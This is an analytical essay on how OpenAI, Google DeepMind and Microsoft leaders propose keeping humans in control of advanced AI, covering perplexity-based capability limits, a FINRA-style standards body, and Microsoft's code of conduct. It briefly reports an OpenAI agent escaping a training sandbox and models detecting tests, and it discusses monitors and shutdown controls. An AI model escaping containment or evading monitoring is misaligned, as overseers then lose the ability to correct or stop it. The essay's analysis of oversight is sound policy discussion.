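The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business decisions* (2026) points out that Altman leaves out another possibility, a market with many competing providers. If decentralisation only means that everyone has access to AI, OpenAI can stay at the centre and still count as decentralising. The article also questions how democratic decisions would work while AI labs spend millions on political lobbying. Altman himself links the principles to OpenAI's business, writing that its huge purchases of computing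 power, which "look weird" beside its revenue, come from its belief in universal prosperity.

*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), published in June, gives the clearest statement of a human role. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. People would set direction, weigh trade-offs and take responsibility, and a key long-term role would be "deciding what is worth doing". People would still set the goals even if AI did all the work. This avoids the weakness of "Three Observations", where the human role depended on AI being a mediocre colleague.

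The same plan makes an automated AI researcher one of OpenAI's three main goals. Altman and Pachocki expect that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff. They argue that alignment is a hard research problem and that people alone won't solve it fast enough. People would therefore depend on AI for the research that is supposed to keep them in charge of AI. The plan also proposes an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when safety work falls behind.

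They also compare AI to electricity. When power lines reached a rural American town in the 1920s, they write, the wonder of light at night soon wore off, but what people decided to do with it lasted. This treats people as customers, who choose how to use the power but not where the lines go. Many rural Americans later gained more control by forming cooperatives that owned the lines.

Altman repeated the theme in a podcast interview with David Senra in August. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI...* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future". He worried that a few companies or people would end up with control and everyone else would lose their say.

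In October he argued against a single superintelligence. This fits his and Pachocki's claim in June that concentrating power makes societies fragile and sharing it makes them more resilient and free. If one system ran everything, whoever controlled it would hold every veto, and nobody could turn to another system when it made a mistake. With many systems, people can compare, switch and refuse. But many systems can also compete, and competition pushes people to hand over decisions to whichever AI acts fastest. Having many superintelligences guards better against a dictator than against gradual disempowerment, so Mowshowitz's question from 2025 remains open.

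On October 29 OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company made human agency one of five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under the revision, models should serve what people value, and a person's instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that. Users therefore set the goals, but OpenAI can veto those outside its firm boundaries. The revision also relies more on the model's judgement where instructions run out, so the model interprets what its user wants more often than before and makes some of the decisions itself. That may be unavoidable with more capable models.

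In early November Altman wrote on X that people must never cede control to superintelligence, and rejected a future in which they only perform tasks that AI decides to reward. O'Shei (2026) called this incoherent in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*. Software developers are free to refuse AI tools, he wrote, but those who do will be outcompeted by colleagues and fired. He exaggerates, but he is right that a formal ability to refuse is worth little if people lose their jobs for refusing.

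### The two principles of November 2026

On November 18 Altman told *The New York Times* that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. He and Greg Brockman both opposed giving up control but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Twelve days later the two published *People must remain in control of the future*. Their differences may be one reason it settles so few details.

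Altman and Brockman start from the belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and that people should stay in control. They consider this a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it, and they look at its development from commercial, national and human perspectives. They write that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. This argument partly fills the gap that The Decoder found in April.

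Their first principle is that there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their reason, which is new in Altman's writing, is that even perfectly aligned AI might not be safe, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). In June 2025 Altman wanted to solve alignment and then spread superintelligence as widely as possible. Now alignment isn't enough, because people can't meaningfully approve or refuse what an AI is doing if they can't follow it.

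The limits could loosen if developers became more confident in their safety methods or if people became more capable. Human capability could mean what a person can do alone, which grows slowly, so the limits would hold for a long time. It could also mean what a person can do with the help of AI. Every better model would then make people more capable and so help to justify the next one, and the limits might never stop anyone.

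Altman and Brockman's second principle is that a developer must show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, roughly as drug law does, so nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous to stop it. As Constantin reported, the test for the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and they think every leading lab should make the same commitment.

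### How OpenAI would measure the limits

OpenAI's proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published eight days before the text on control, Pachocki (2026) writes that the specialised techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, learning to predict a very large body of text. Progress at prediction should therefore track progress in general ability.

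A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. The published scores are averages over N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(actual next token, given everything before it)

A model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. Perplexity is the exponential of this score, and can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). If these scores use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.2. Over this seemingly small drop, the models became able to hold a fluent conversation, then to do expert-level cybersecurity, and most recently to solve open problems in mathematics.

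Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when scores reach about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects today's ways of checking models to work less well as this happens, partly because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. So he wants developers to commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Labs would also check one another's safety claims.

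The objections to perplexity are mostly good, though some are easier to fix than others. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their average losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. Comparing these averages directly would put Anthropic much closer to any limit. Labs could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and by scoring every model on the same text.

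Faisal writes that OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check the numbers. But private text has the advantage that rivals can't have trained on it, which suggests that an independent body should hold the test text and run the scoring.

More seriously, perplexity misses gains from methods such as chain-of-thought reasoning, as Pachocki concedes. A lab could stop at the agreed score and keep making its models more capable by other means. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, adds that a prediction score can't show what an agent will do once it has access to real systems. He would rather test models on tasks in isolated environments. This is a strong argument against using perplexity alone, but Pachocki doesn't propose that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good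 candidate for one measure among several. He also quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than measuring computing power, because labs keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing.

In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, the writer Mike Brock (2026) rejects measuring intelligence by amount. Brock compares such measurement to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which one scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard, so the steps don't represent equal differences in hardness. A rule that no model may pass a certain point can survive this objection, since it needs only a ranking. But a limit on how much smarter than people AI becomes requires measuring a distance, and perplexity compares models with one another and includes no reference point for human ability.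 In practice that limit would have to rely on the test of monitorability, which depends on what people can still follow.

### Whether these are limits at all

Downes sees no limits in these principles. He wrote only a few lines about them, but OpenAI's text gives his view considerable support. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. They leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but don't say how society would decide. They also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

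The best reply to Downes is that a movable limit can still be a limit. Regulators often change speed limits and safety standards, and drivers and manufacturers have to obey them in the meantime. The test is whether someone other than the developer decides when the limit moves, and on what evidence. Pachocki's proposal for a concrete milestone and a public score could become such a rule. It hasn't yet, so Downes is right about the current text but probably too quick to dismiss what could come of it.

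Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for worrying about AI's speed as if somebody else were in charge of it. OpenAI answers that careful companies fall behind without shared rules. Yet hours before OpenAI published its text, Amodei had announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and says that this came "at a real competitive cost". Companies can evidently slow down alone for a few weeks, but it is much less clear whether they could do so for a year.

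Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, called OpenAI's text "excellent" but added that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan". In *Being Against Handoverism*, published the next day, he argued that AI leaders know people don't want a handover but have no better idea than to hope that something democratic will turn up. He considers every alternative worse than a handover, except not building superintelligence at all. Altman and Brockman accept that exception in principle, saying they would rather never build it, but they name no finding that would make them stop.

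### What changed and why

Altman already held many of these views in 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* (2023) reported that he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted people to set the limits and goals of superintelligence democratically and users to have "a lot of control" within them. They also suggested that developers might agree to cap how fast frontier AI improves each year. Altman has wanted broad access throughout, and he has never named the body through which society would decide.

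The kind of agency Altman writes about did change. In February 2025 he praised the determination of individuals, but by late 2026 he was writing about humanity's control over its future. A personal AI can help a determined individual, but humanity needs institutions to control its future, and OpenAI has described those in far less detail than its products. Altman also stopped treating alignment as sufficient, and moved from a cap on the speed of progress to a cap on the level AI reaches.

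Altman may simply have changed his mind. The best evidence is that OpenAI put itself at a disadvantage by pausing training and publishing scores that Pachocki admits give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. The argument for limits also came after an agent had escaped, which ought to change someone's mind.

Public hostility probably explains some of the tone. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls a handover to AI "extremely unpopular" with the public. The idea got more attention after Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, described an employee of a big AI lab who calmly expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity. According to gentic.news, which relied on a social media summary, Altman complained in a CNBC interview that the industry has failed to explain how people stay in control, and called the message that AI will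 destroy all jobs "terrible". These remarks show that he is thinking about how the message sounds. But he had been making the same case since at least June, and Teslo's essay appeared on November 11, so the outcry can't have prompted him to start.

A wish to avoid regulation fits the November text better than it fits Altman's other statements that year. In November, Altman and Brockman ask labs to agree among themselves and, as Faisal notes, don't mention government involvement, whereas Amodei published detailed proposals for legislation the same day. But in September Altman had asked the UN Security Council for shared standards among countries, and in June he wanted an international body that could slow development down. A company that only wanted to keep governments away would be unlikely to propose either.

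The timing most readily suggests competition with Anthropic as a motive. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* presented Altman's August remarks as a reference to Amodei, and the November text appeared within hours of Amodei's essay. The argument against a single superintelligence also suits a company that wants to sell a personal AI to everyone on Earth. None of this shows that Altman is insincere, since he could believe what he says and also benefit from saying it.

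The public evidence can't fully separate these motives, but it supports a real change of mind about limits better than it supports a purely commercial explanation. Rivalry and public anger seem to have affected when and how forcefully Altman spoke. OpenAI's newest models already score below 0.8, so a harder test may come fairly soon. Downes will have been right if the models reach Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 with no limit in place and the company keeps training.

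## Hassabis on radical abundance and new philosophy

Hassabis has published much less about life after AGI than Amodei or Altman. His one essay on the subject, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 14, 2026), is mostly about safety testing. The rest of his view comes from interviews and panels, where he often admits that he hasn't worked out the answer. He hopes that AI will end scarcity and give people less reason to fight one another. He leaves the question of how they should live after that to philosophers, economists and the public.

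### From cheap energy to cooperation

Hassabis calls the world he hopes for "radical abundance". He explained it most fully in an April 2025 TIME interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). His argument starts with "root-node problems", such as disease and energy, whose solutions make many other problems easier to solve. If AI helps to develop fusion power, much better batteries, and superconductors that carry electricity without loss, he argues, clean energy would cost almost nothing. Dry countries could then turn seawater into drinking water, and splitting seawater into hydrogen and oxygen would provide rocket fuel. People could eventually mine asteroids, though he expects the infrastructure to take decades.

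Hassabis thinks that a world of limited resources ends up as a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only what another loses, and that this is a major cause of conflict and inequality. If resources stopped being scarce, people could become richer without taking anything from anyone else. He told WIRED in 2025 that he hoped this would make people less selfish, and that society would need philosophers and social scientists to help it change its outlook.

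The scientific part of this argument has the most evidence behind it. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of over 200 million proteins, and more than three million researchers use it, as Lichtenberg reported. But developing a cure takes much more than knowing a protein's structure, and in February 2026 the cancer drugs at Isomorphic Labs were still in preclinical trials, before any testing on patients. Hassabis expects AI to advance more slowly in the natural sciences than in mathematics, because researchers have to test new compounds in the real world. Even if fuel were free, electricity would still cost money, because someone would have to pay for the power stations and cables.

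Hassabis is optimistic about technology but somewhat pessimistic about people. He told Perrigo that he doesn't expect countries to act together on climate change quickly enough, and compared AI to the cavalry arriving. Cheap clean energy would let them cut emissions without anyone agreeing to a sacrifice. That would be wonderful, but people would gain a stable climate without getting better at making decisions together.

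### Sharing what AI produces

Steven Levy, who conducted the WIRED interview, doubted that abundance would make people cooperate. He pointed out that Western societies already have enormous wealth and don't share it fairly. Hassabis agreed that people are bad at cooperating, but answered that two countries that quarrel over a river, for example, would have less to quarrel about once both could afford to desalinate seawater.

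The example applies where cooperation fails because it costs too much, but not where somebody profits from keeping others out. Even if energy were free, the owner of the only desalination plant on a coast could charge a high price for water that costs almost nothing to make, and the people who live there might go without.

The sociologist James Hughes objects that abundance will bring a struggle over distribution. A simple example supports him. Suppose two groups would each have 10 units of wealth on their own, but 100 between them if they worked together. They should cooperate, since any split that gives each group more than 10 makes both better off. But they still have to agree on a split, and every extra unit for one group leaves one less for the other. So even if the game stops being zero-sum overall, dividing the gains can still be a zero-sum fight. In Hassabis's favour, a group that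 already has 40 units has less reason to fight over the next one than a group that has 4.

The larger problem is that the stronger group might not share at all. In the example, it needs the other group's cooperation to produce the 100. If AI let it produce nearly as much alone, it would have little reason to offer anything. Perrigo raised a version of this problem with Hassabis, suggesting that citizens won democracy largely because they could withhold their labour or threaten to overthrow the state, and that AGI might take away both powers. Hassabis replied, "Maybe we have to evolve to something else that's better", and added that democracy has problems too.

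Amodei would be unlikely to say that, since he most wants to protect liberal democracy. Hassabis's answer was unprepared, so making too much of it would be unfair, and earlier in the same interview he worried that democratic values might not win out. He also conceded that people would probably still want power, and that politics would have to deal with it. But he didn't suggest how ordinary people would keep a say, beyond predicting that the world would need "a new political philosophy".

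### Leaving the hard questions to others

Hassabis told Perrigo that he could say what would happen technologically, but hadn't spent much time on how a society would redistribute wealth, "although probably I increasingly should". He said top economists should be thinking about that, and he wanted "some great new philosophers" to think about meaning and purpose. In the July essay, he asks what economic models a post-scarcity world would need, what values people want to live by, and how the human condition might change. He writes that technologists alone can't and shouldn't settle these questions.

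On a Davos panel with Amodei in January 2026, Hassabis said that the problem of distributing the new wealth fairly "may be easier to solve, strangely" than the loss of the purpose people get from their jobs. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, had asked whether governments understood the scale of what was coming. Hassabis said he was constantly surprised that so few professional economists were studying it, and he wasn't sure that the right institutions existed to distribute the wealth. He was optimistic about purpose too, because people already put great effort into things like art and extreme sports that have little to do with money, and they might also explore the stars.

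Distributing wealth is probably an easier intellectual problem than supplying purpose, because governments already know how to tax, pay benefits and set up public funds, but none has a method for giving people purpose. Distribution looks harder politically, since it requires powerful people to give something up, while someone who has lost a job can take up painting or mountaineering without asking permission. Treating distribution as the easier question also risks leaving it to experts, who would then decide what most people receive.

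Since 2020, Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at Google DeepMind, has argued against the assumption behind this division of labour, that technical work can go ahead without settling questions of value. Baird (2026) profiled him for the *Guardian* in *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’*. According to 虎嗅网's *伊阿宋·加布里埃尔* (2026), a Chinese summary of the profile, Gabriel holds that alignment is also an ethical and political problem, because somebody has to choose whose values go into the AI and who makes that choice. Even the training method may favour one answer, so if Gabriel is right, engineers have already begun to settle questions that were meant for philosophers. Systems that learn by maximising a score fit more easily with utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total good they produce, than with theories based on rights or virtues.

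Companies also answer some of these questions. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained a pledge that the military would never use DeepMind's AI. By 2025 Google was selling AI, including DeepMind's, to the US and Israeli militaries. Hassabis told Perrigo that he hadn't compromised. He said that the world had become more dangerous and that the benefits of any project still had to substantially outweigh the risks. That may be a good argument, but Google changed its rules without anything like the society-wide discussion he wants on the future of humanity.

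### What people would decide, and when

The July essay calls the time before AGI a "precious window" for shaping the technology. In April 2025 and at Davos, Hassabis put AGI about five to ten years away, but by July 2026 he thought it was "probably only a few short years away". He also expects AGI to have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. British workers took about a century to win legal unions, free schooling and the vote, so at that speed their successors would have about a decade to win comparable gains.

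The most concrete decisions in the essay are about safety. Hassabis wants the United States to set up a standards body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. It would work as follows:

- The body would set benchmarks to define which models count as "frontier", and update them as AI improves. Smaller models from startups and universities would be exempt.
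- Developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous skills in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and of signs of deception.
- Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States, whether it was American or foreign, open or closed.
- If the dangers grew serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

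This would give a named body a real veto, which is more than Altman and Brockman offered four months later. Most of its members would be experts. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wants a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, alongside people from industry, government and open-source projects. AI companies would pay for most of it. He mentioned no seats for ordinary citizens. Other countries would join later, if the American framework led to shared international standards.

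A technical board is a reasonable choice for deciding whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. It has no special authority on what people should live for, and Hassabis doesn't suggest that it should have any. For such questions he calls on "every part of society to come together", but he proposes no assembly, vote or timetable, so he is less specific about these decisions than about the ones experts would make.

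The plan also depends on collective action, which Hassabis has little faith in on climate. The best defence is that fewer parties would have to cooperate, since only a handful of companies build frontier models, while nearly everyone on Earth burns fuel. He told Axios that the other lab leaders agreed with him at a high level and that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

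Hassabis seems to want more time. At Davos he said that a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get this right, and Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's longer timeline to his own. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Hassabis backed him more cautiously than Altman and Elon Musk did, according to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026). But on the same Davos panel Hassabis said, with some pride, that Google DeepMind was getting used to shipping its models "more and more quickly".

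People would make some decisions in their jobs during this period. Hassabis told Perrigo that he expected new jobs in which someone manages a set of AI agents and comes up with the idea for a piece of research, including why it is worth doing. That resembles Altman's phrase about deciding what is worth doing. But Hassabis's test for AGI is whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from what Einstein knew at the time. An AI that passed could also come up with the research ideas, so once AGI arrived, people would keep that role only if they chose to reserve it for themselves.

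### Philosophy at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has acted on the call for philosophers and economists. Gabriel, a former research fellow at Oxford, now leads a team there that studies how AGI would affect the economy, politics and society. In January 2026 the company advertised for a "Chief AGI Economist", calling the economy one of the least understood questions about a world after AGI, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026).

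On September 16, Google and Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI for a general audience. Curi (2026) reported in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, is its managing editor and works alongside Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. The three wrote that society needs broad debate to reach a consensus on what to do about AGI.

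One of the launch essays, by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, evaluates eleven policies for dealing with economic disruption. In another, *Principles for a New Utopianism*, the Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave (2026) argues that avoiding disaster isn't enough and that "we must decide what transformations we want". After the turmoil of the twentieth century, he recommends a utopianism of "humility and hope". *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), a later essay, suggests that AGI may come as societies of AI agents rather than a single mind, and that people would have to learn to govern and live with them. Such a group could do things that no single model can, so Hassabis's standards body might miss some dangers if it tested models one at a time.

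The DeepMind Institute gives outsiders like Cave a platform but no power over Google. It describes its essays as "conversation starters" and warns readers not to take them for the company's official view. That protects the writers' independence, but it also means that nobody at Google has to act on what they write. Gabriel's work suggests that philosophers can sometimes influence products. His team warned early on that fluent chatbots would lead people to treat them as human, and Google now tells its models not to pretend to be people. But changing how a chatbot talks about itself costs Google fairly little, so an argument that delayed a profitable model would be better evidence of influence.

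### Too much meaning

The economist Tyler Cowen challenged Hassabis's worry about purpose in a July 8 talk at Google DeepMind, to an audience that included many philosophers. Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, mocked the idea that people will sit around playing the flute and petting sheep. He expects them to be busy for a long time rebuilding every institution, from companies and think tanks to governments. He thinks this would be the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken and would leave people "drenched in meaning" to the point of exhaustion.

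Cowen thinks the rebuilding will take much longer than some people in AI expect. The United States needed 40 years to make good use of electricity, and although he expects AI to spread faster, he thinks people will still be the bottleneck. He also thinks the rebuilding could go badly. As an example, he said Buffalo, New York, has beautiful buildings from before 1940 and ugly ones from after the Second World War. He said he would "run away screaming" if Americans had to rewrite their constitution today.

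If Cowen is right, people would make more decisions after AGI than Hassabis's picture of art and sport suggests. They would debate where legitimate authority lies when AI has more knowledge than governments. Cowen expects AI to become better than people at this debate, but he doesn't think people will let it debate for them. He also admits that the outcome may not be "narrowly democratic in the traditional sense".

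His evidence comes mostly from people like himself. He is busier because of AI, and he assumes that his audience at Google DeepMind is too. But much of the work he describes comes from fear of falling behind, which can keep people busy without giving them any say. He expects two of the largest sources of jobs to be collecting data for AI and taking part in experiments, sometimes as the subject. He also guesses that over 20 to 25 years about two-thirds of the well-paid professionals who succeed by following the rules will be "toast", though they won't starve. Those people, former law partners for example, might not find their lives very meaningful.

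Cowen's argument also postpones Hassabis's problem more than it solves it. Cowen expects a "leisure dividend" eventually, but at 64 he doubts he will live to see it unless AI greatly extends his life. Younger people may still have to work out what to do with their time.

Cowen predicts that philosophy will matter more and feel closer to ordinary life, but that there will be fewer professional intellectuals, and that companies, religious bodies, wealthy patrons and spouses will support them. Hassabis's new philosophers might then depend on companies like Google for their income. They would also have to work fast, since Cowen pictures people deciding how an institution should work and having to start again three months later, when the next models come out.

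## Microsoft AI on superintelligence that serves people

Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg in 2010. Hassabis expects AGI to arrive and wants society to work out how to live with it, but Suleyman wants developers to decide first which kinds of AI are worth building. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) argued for a limited, controllable kind.

### Superintelligence with limits

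Suleyman uses "humanist" to mean that AI exists to improve human lives and that people outrank it. "Humans matter more than AI", he writes, and he wants humanity to remain "at the top of the food chain". He takes the word from a tradition that he says resisted orthodoxy and totalitarianism and defended people's dignity and freedom to reason. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), a version for Project Syndicate, he writes that AI must "forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity".

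Suleyman begins his case for limits by describing a system without them. It would learn how to learn, so it would probably keep improving until it far surpassed people at everything. Its developers would have to contain it, by keeping it secure and under control, and align it, by making it care enough about people not to harm them. Because the system would keep changing, they could never stop doing either, and every other company and government would have to be just as careful. Suleyman writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how anyone could guarantee its safety.

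So he prefers a series of superintelligences for separate fields, with real restrictions on their autonomy. He thinks these would be easier to contain and align, and would still bring almost all the benefits. That seems sensible. If a system only reads scans, people can test it on scans whose answers they already know, and it doesn't need a bank account or open internet access.

Suleyman's main example is medicine. He expects "medical superintelligence" within a few years, which would make expert diagnosis available everywhere. His evidence is MAI-DxO, Microsoft's "orchestrator", a program that coordinates AI models on a case. Suleyman reports that it solved 85% of the diagnostic puzzles it was given from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors solved about 20% at most and ordered many more expensive tests. These puzzles are famously hard, so the result may be weak evidence about everyday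 clinical practice.

He also predicts cheap, abundant renewable energy before 2040, with AI helping to develop better batteries, new materials and eventually fusion power. He promises a cheap AI companion to everyone who wants one. It would help people learn, get things done and feel supported, and it would push back when that was in their interest.

Specialisation describes the medical system well, but it describes the companion and the energy research system rather poorly. A companion that helps with schoolwork, errands and loneliness isn't limited to one field, and it can't push back in someone's interest without judging what that interest is. Energy research covers so much physics, chemistry and engineering that an AI able to lead it might be close to a general scientist.

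### AI that should not seem to be a person

Suleyman (2025) had already proposed another limit in August, in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He warned of "Seemingly Conscious AI", which would have no inner experience but would imitate consciousness so well that many people would believe it was conscious. He thought developers could build it within two or three years by combining fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, claims to have feelings, and the freedom to set goals and use tools. He feared that people would become attached to such systems and then campaign for AI rights, or even AI citizenship.

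Suleyman wants AI to present itself only as AI. It should never claim to feel shame or jealousy, to suffer, or to wish for a life of its own. Developers might build in moments that break the illusion of consciousness, and the law might require them to. But Suleyman admits that the features that make AI seem conscious also make it useful. A companion that remembers everything and rarely asks for approval is more helpful and more like a person. Microsoft would have to limit its own product to follow this approach.

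In the same essay, he called it "simplistic anthropomorphism" to fear that AI could develop deception or runaway self-improvement without anyone designing it to. By November he was writing that nobody knows what might emerge from autonomous systems that constantly improve. The later view looks wiser, since presumably nobody designed OpenAI's agent to escape from its sandbox in September 2026.

That month, *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) criticized Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in which the company says it isn't sure whether Claude is a "moral patient", a being whose interests count morally. Suleyman argues that an AI trained to think it may be conscious could act as if it were entitled to freedom, and that people might then be unable to control it.

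This prediction about the effects of training could be right, but Anthropic also trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, so a developer can at least try to teach both. In a LessWrong discussion of *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, one reader had the opposite worry, that Suleyman would conclude that no ethical concern about digital minds is ever valid. If an AI became conscious, a rule that it must never say so would make its consciousness harder to discover.

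### The draft code of conduct

On September 14, 2026, Microsoft AI published draft rules for its own models, which it calls MAI models. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* runs to 37 pages, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, and took five to six months to prepare, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, a close reading for companies that might use the models, described these rules among others:

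- A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown.
- It must not hide information from human auditors or obscure the record of its actions.
- When it works autonomously, it has an agreed stopping condition, and it needs new authorisation to go further.
- Instructions that it finds in files, on web pages or in messages from other AI systems have no authority by default.
- It must fail at a task if success would meaningfully violate the code.

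The last rule addresses the familiar danger that an AI with a goal may treat every restriction as an obstacle. Suppose a company tells an agent to repair a server by midnight, and the agent finds it lacks the necessary permission. Under the code, it should stop and report the problem, even if it has found an administrator's password that would let it finish the job.

Microsoft doesn't yet use the code to train its models. It plans to revise the draft towards the end of the year and use the new version for models from 2027 onwards. It describes the code as a goal and doesn't promise that its current models follow it. The code doesn't cover other companies' models, even when Microsoft hosts or uses them.

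MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) reported that Microsoft also predicts in the draft that superintelligent systems will surpass people at most tasks in the next decade. In November 2025, Suleyman put much of his hope in limiting each system to one field. The published rules are mostly about obedience, which matters more if systems turn out to be general.

### Nadella's emergency brake

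Training a model to accept shutdown doesn't guarantee that it will. In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed controls that don't depend on the model's cooperation. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his argument that companies should treat advanced models like powerful insiders, who may have no bad intentions but can still make mistakes or fall under an attacker's influence. Companies already check insiders' identities, limit their access and record what they do.

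With AI, Nadella wants these controls to sit outside the model. An authorised person "should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task". No model should check its own work, and every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter. When a system fails, the company should quickly tell the people affected. He also insists that models show their reasoning, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to make them report it faithfully and reliably.

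An external way to stop a model is more reliable than the model's own assurances, but someone has to notice the problem in time. If an agent can delete a database in two seconds, no one will react fast enough to stop it, so Nadella's limits on access probably matter more for fast mistakes.

Nadella wants to separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Companies like Microsoft and OpenAI would supply the intelligence, and customers would decide what a model may access and do. Customers would also bear more of the burden. Bloomberg's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for 'Emergency Brake' on Advanced AI* (2026) reported his warning that companies shouldn't simply rely on assurances from model makers, and The Business Index's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026) concluded that buyers now bear the cost and liability. A village clinic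 probably can't pay staff to monitor its models overnight, as a large bank can.

### Who the controlling human is

Suleyman wants to keep "humanity in the driving seat", but specific people would have to exercise that control, and Microsoft's draft suggests who they would be. Models are to follow the code first, then the policies of "operators" (the organisations and individuals that build products on MAI models), and then the preferences of users.

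Microsoft writes the code, so it ranks highest in this order. It also sets separate rules of conduct for the customers of its AI services. The public has no place in the order but has some influence from outside, because the ranking doesn't change anyone's legal obligations.

The standards of control set by Nadella and the draft code leave much open. Suppose a hospital buys a system that estimates each patient's chance of having a certain cancer and recommends a scan for anyone above 5%. Because scans are expensive, the managers raise the threshold to 10%. A woman with a 7% chance, who would have had a scan last month, now goes home without one. The system is under control by those standards, because it did exactly what the hospital wanted, recorded its recommendation, hid nothing, and would have stopped at once if an authorised technician had told it to.

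The patient hasn't chosen the threshold at which the system recommends a scan. She isn't the operator, and she isn't the user either, since her doctor types in the symptoms. She can refuse a scan that the system recommends but can't insist on one that it doesn't. Her doctor might order the scan anyway if the hospital allows it, but the model will rank the hospital's policy above the doctor's preference. Citizens haven't chosen the threshold either, unless a public authority they elect has set it.

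Hospitals rationed scans long before AI, so it would be unfair to blame Suleyman for rationing. AI could still leave patients worse off, because a single setting would apply to all of them at once, whereas some doctors might have quietly bent the old rule for a patient who worried them. It could also help patients, because the hospital's records would show how many people with a 7% chance of cancer went home and later turned out to have it. The public would learn this only if the hospital had to publish it.

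Operator control means someone with authority over a system can direct, correct and stop it. Public control means the people a system affects can decide, directly or through representatives, what it is for and who may operate it. In the hospital, public control might be a patients' panel with a vote on the threshold, or a right of appeal to an independent doctor. Microsoft's order of authority permits such arrangements but doesn't require them.

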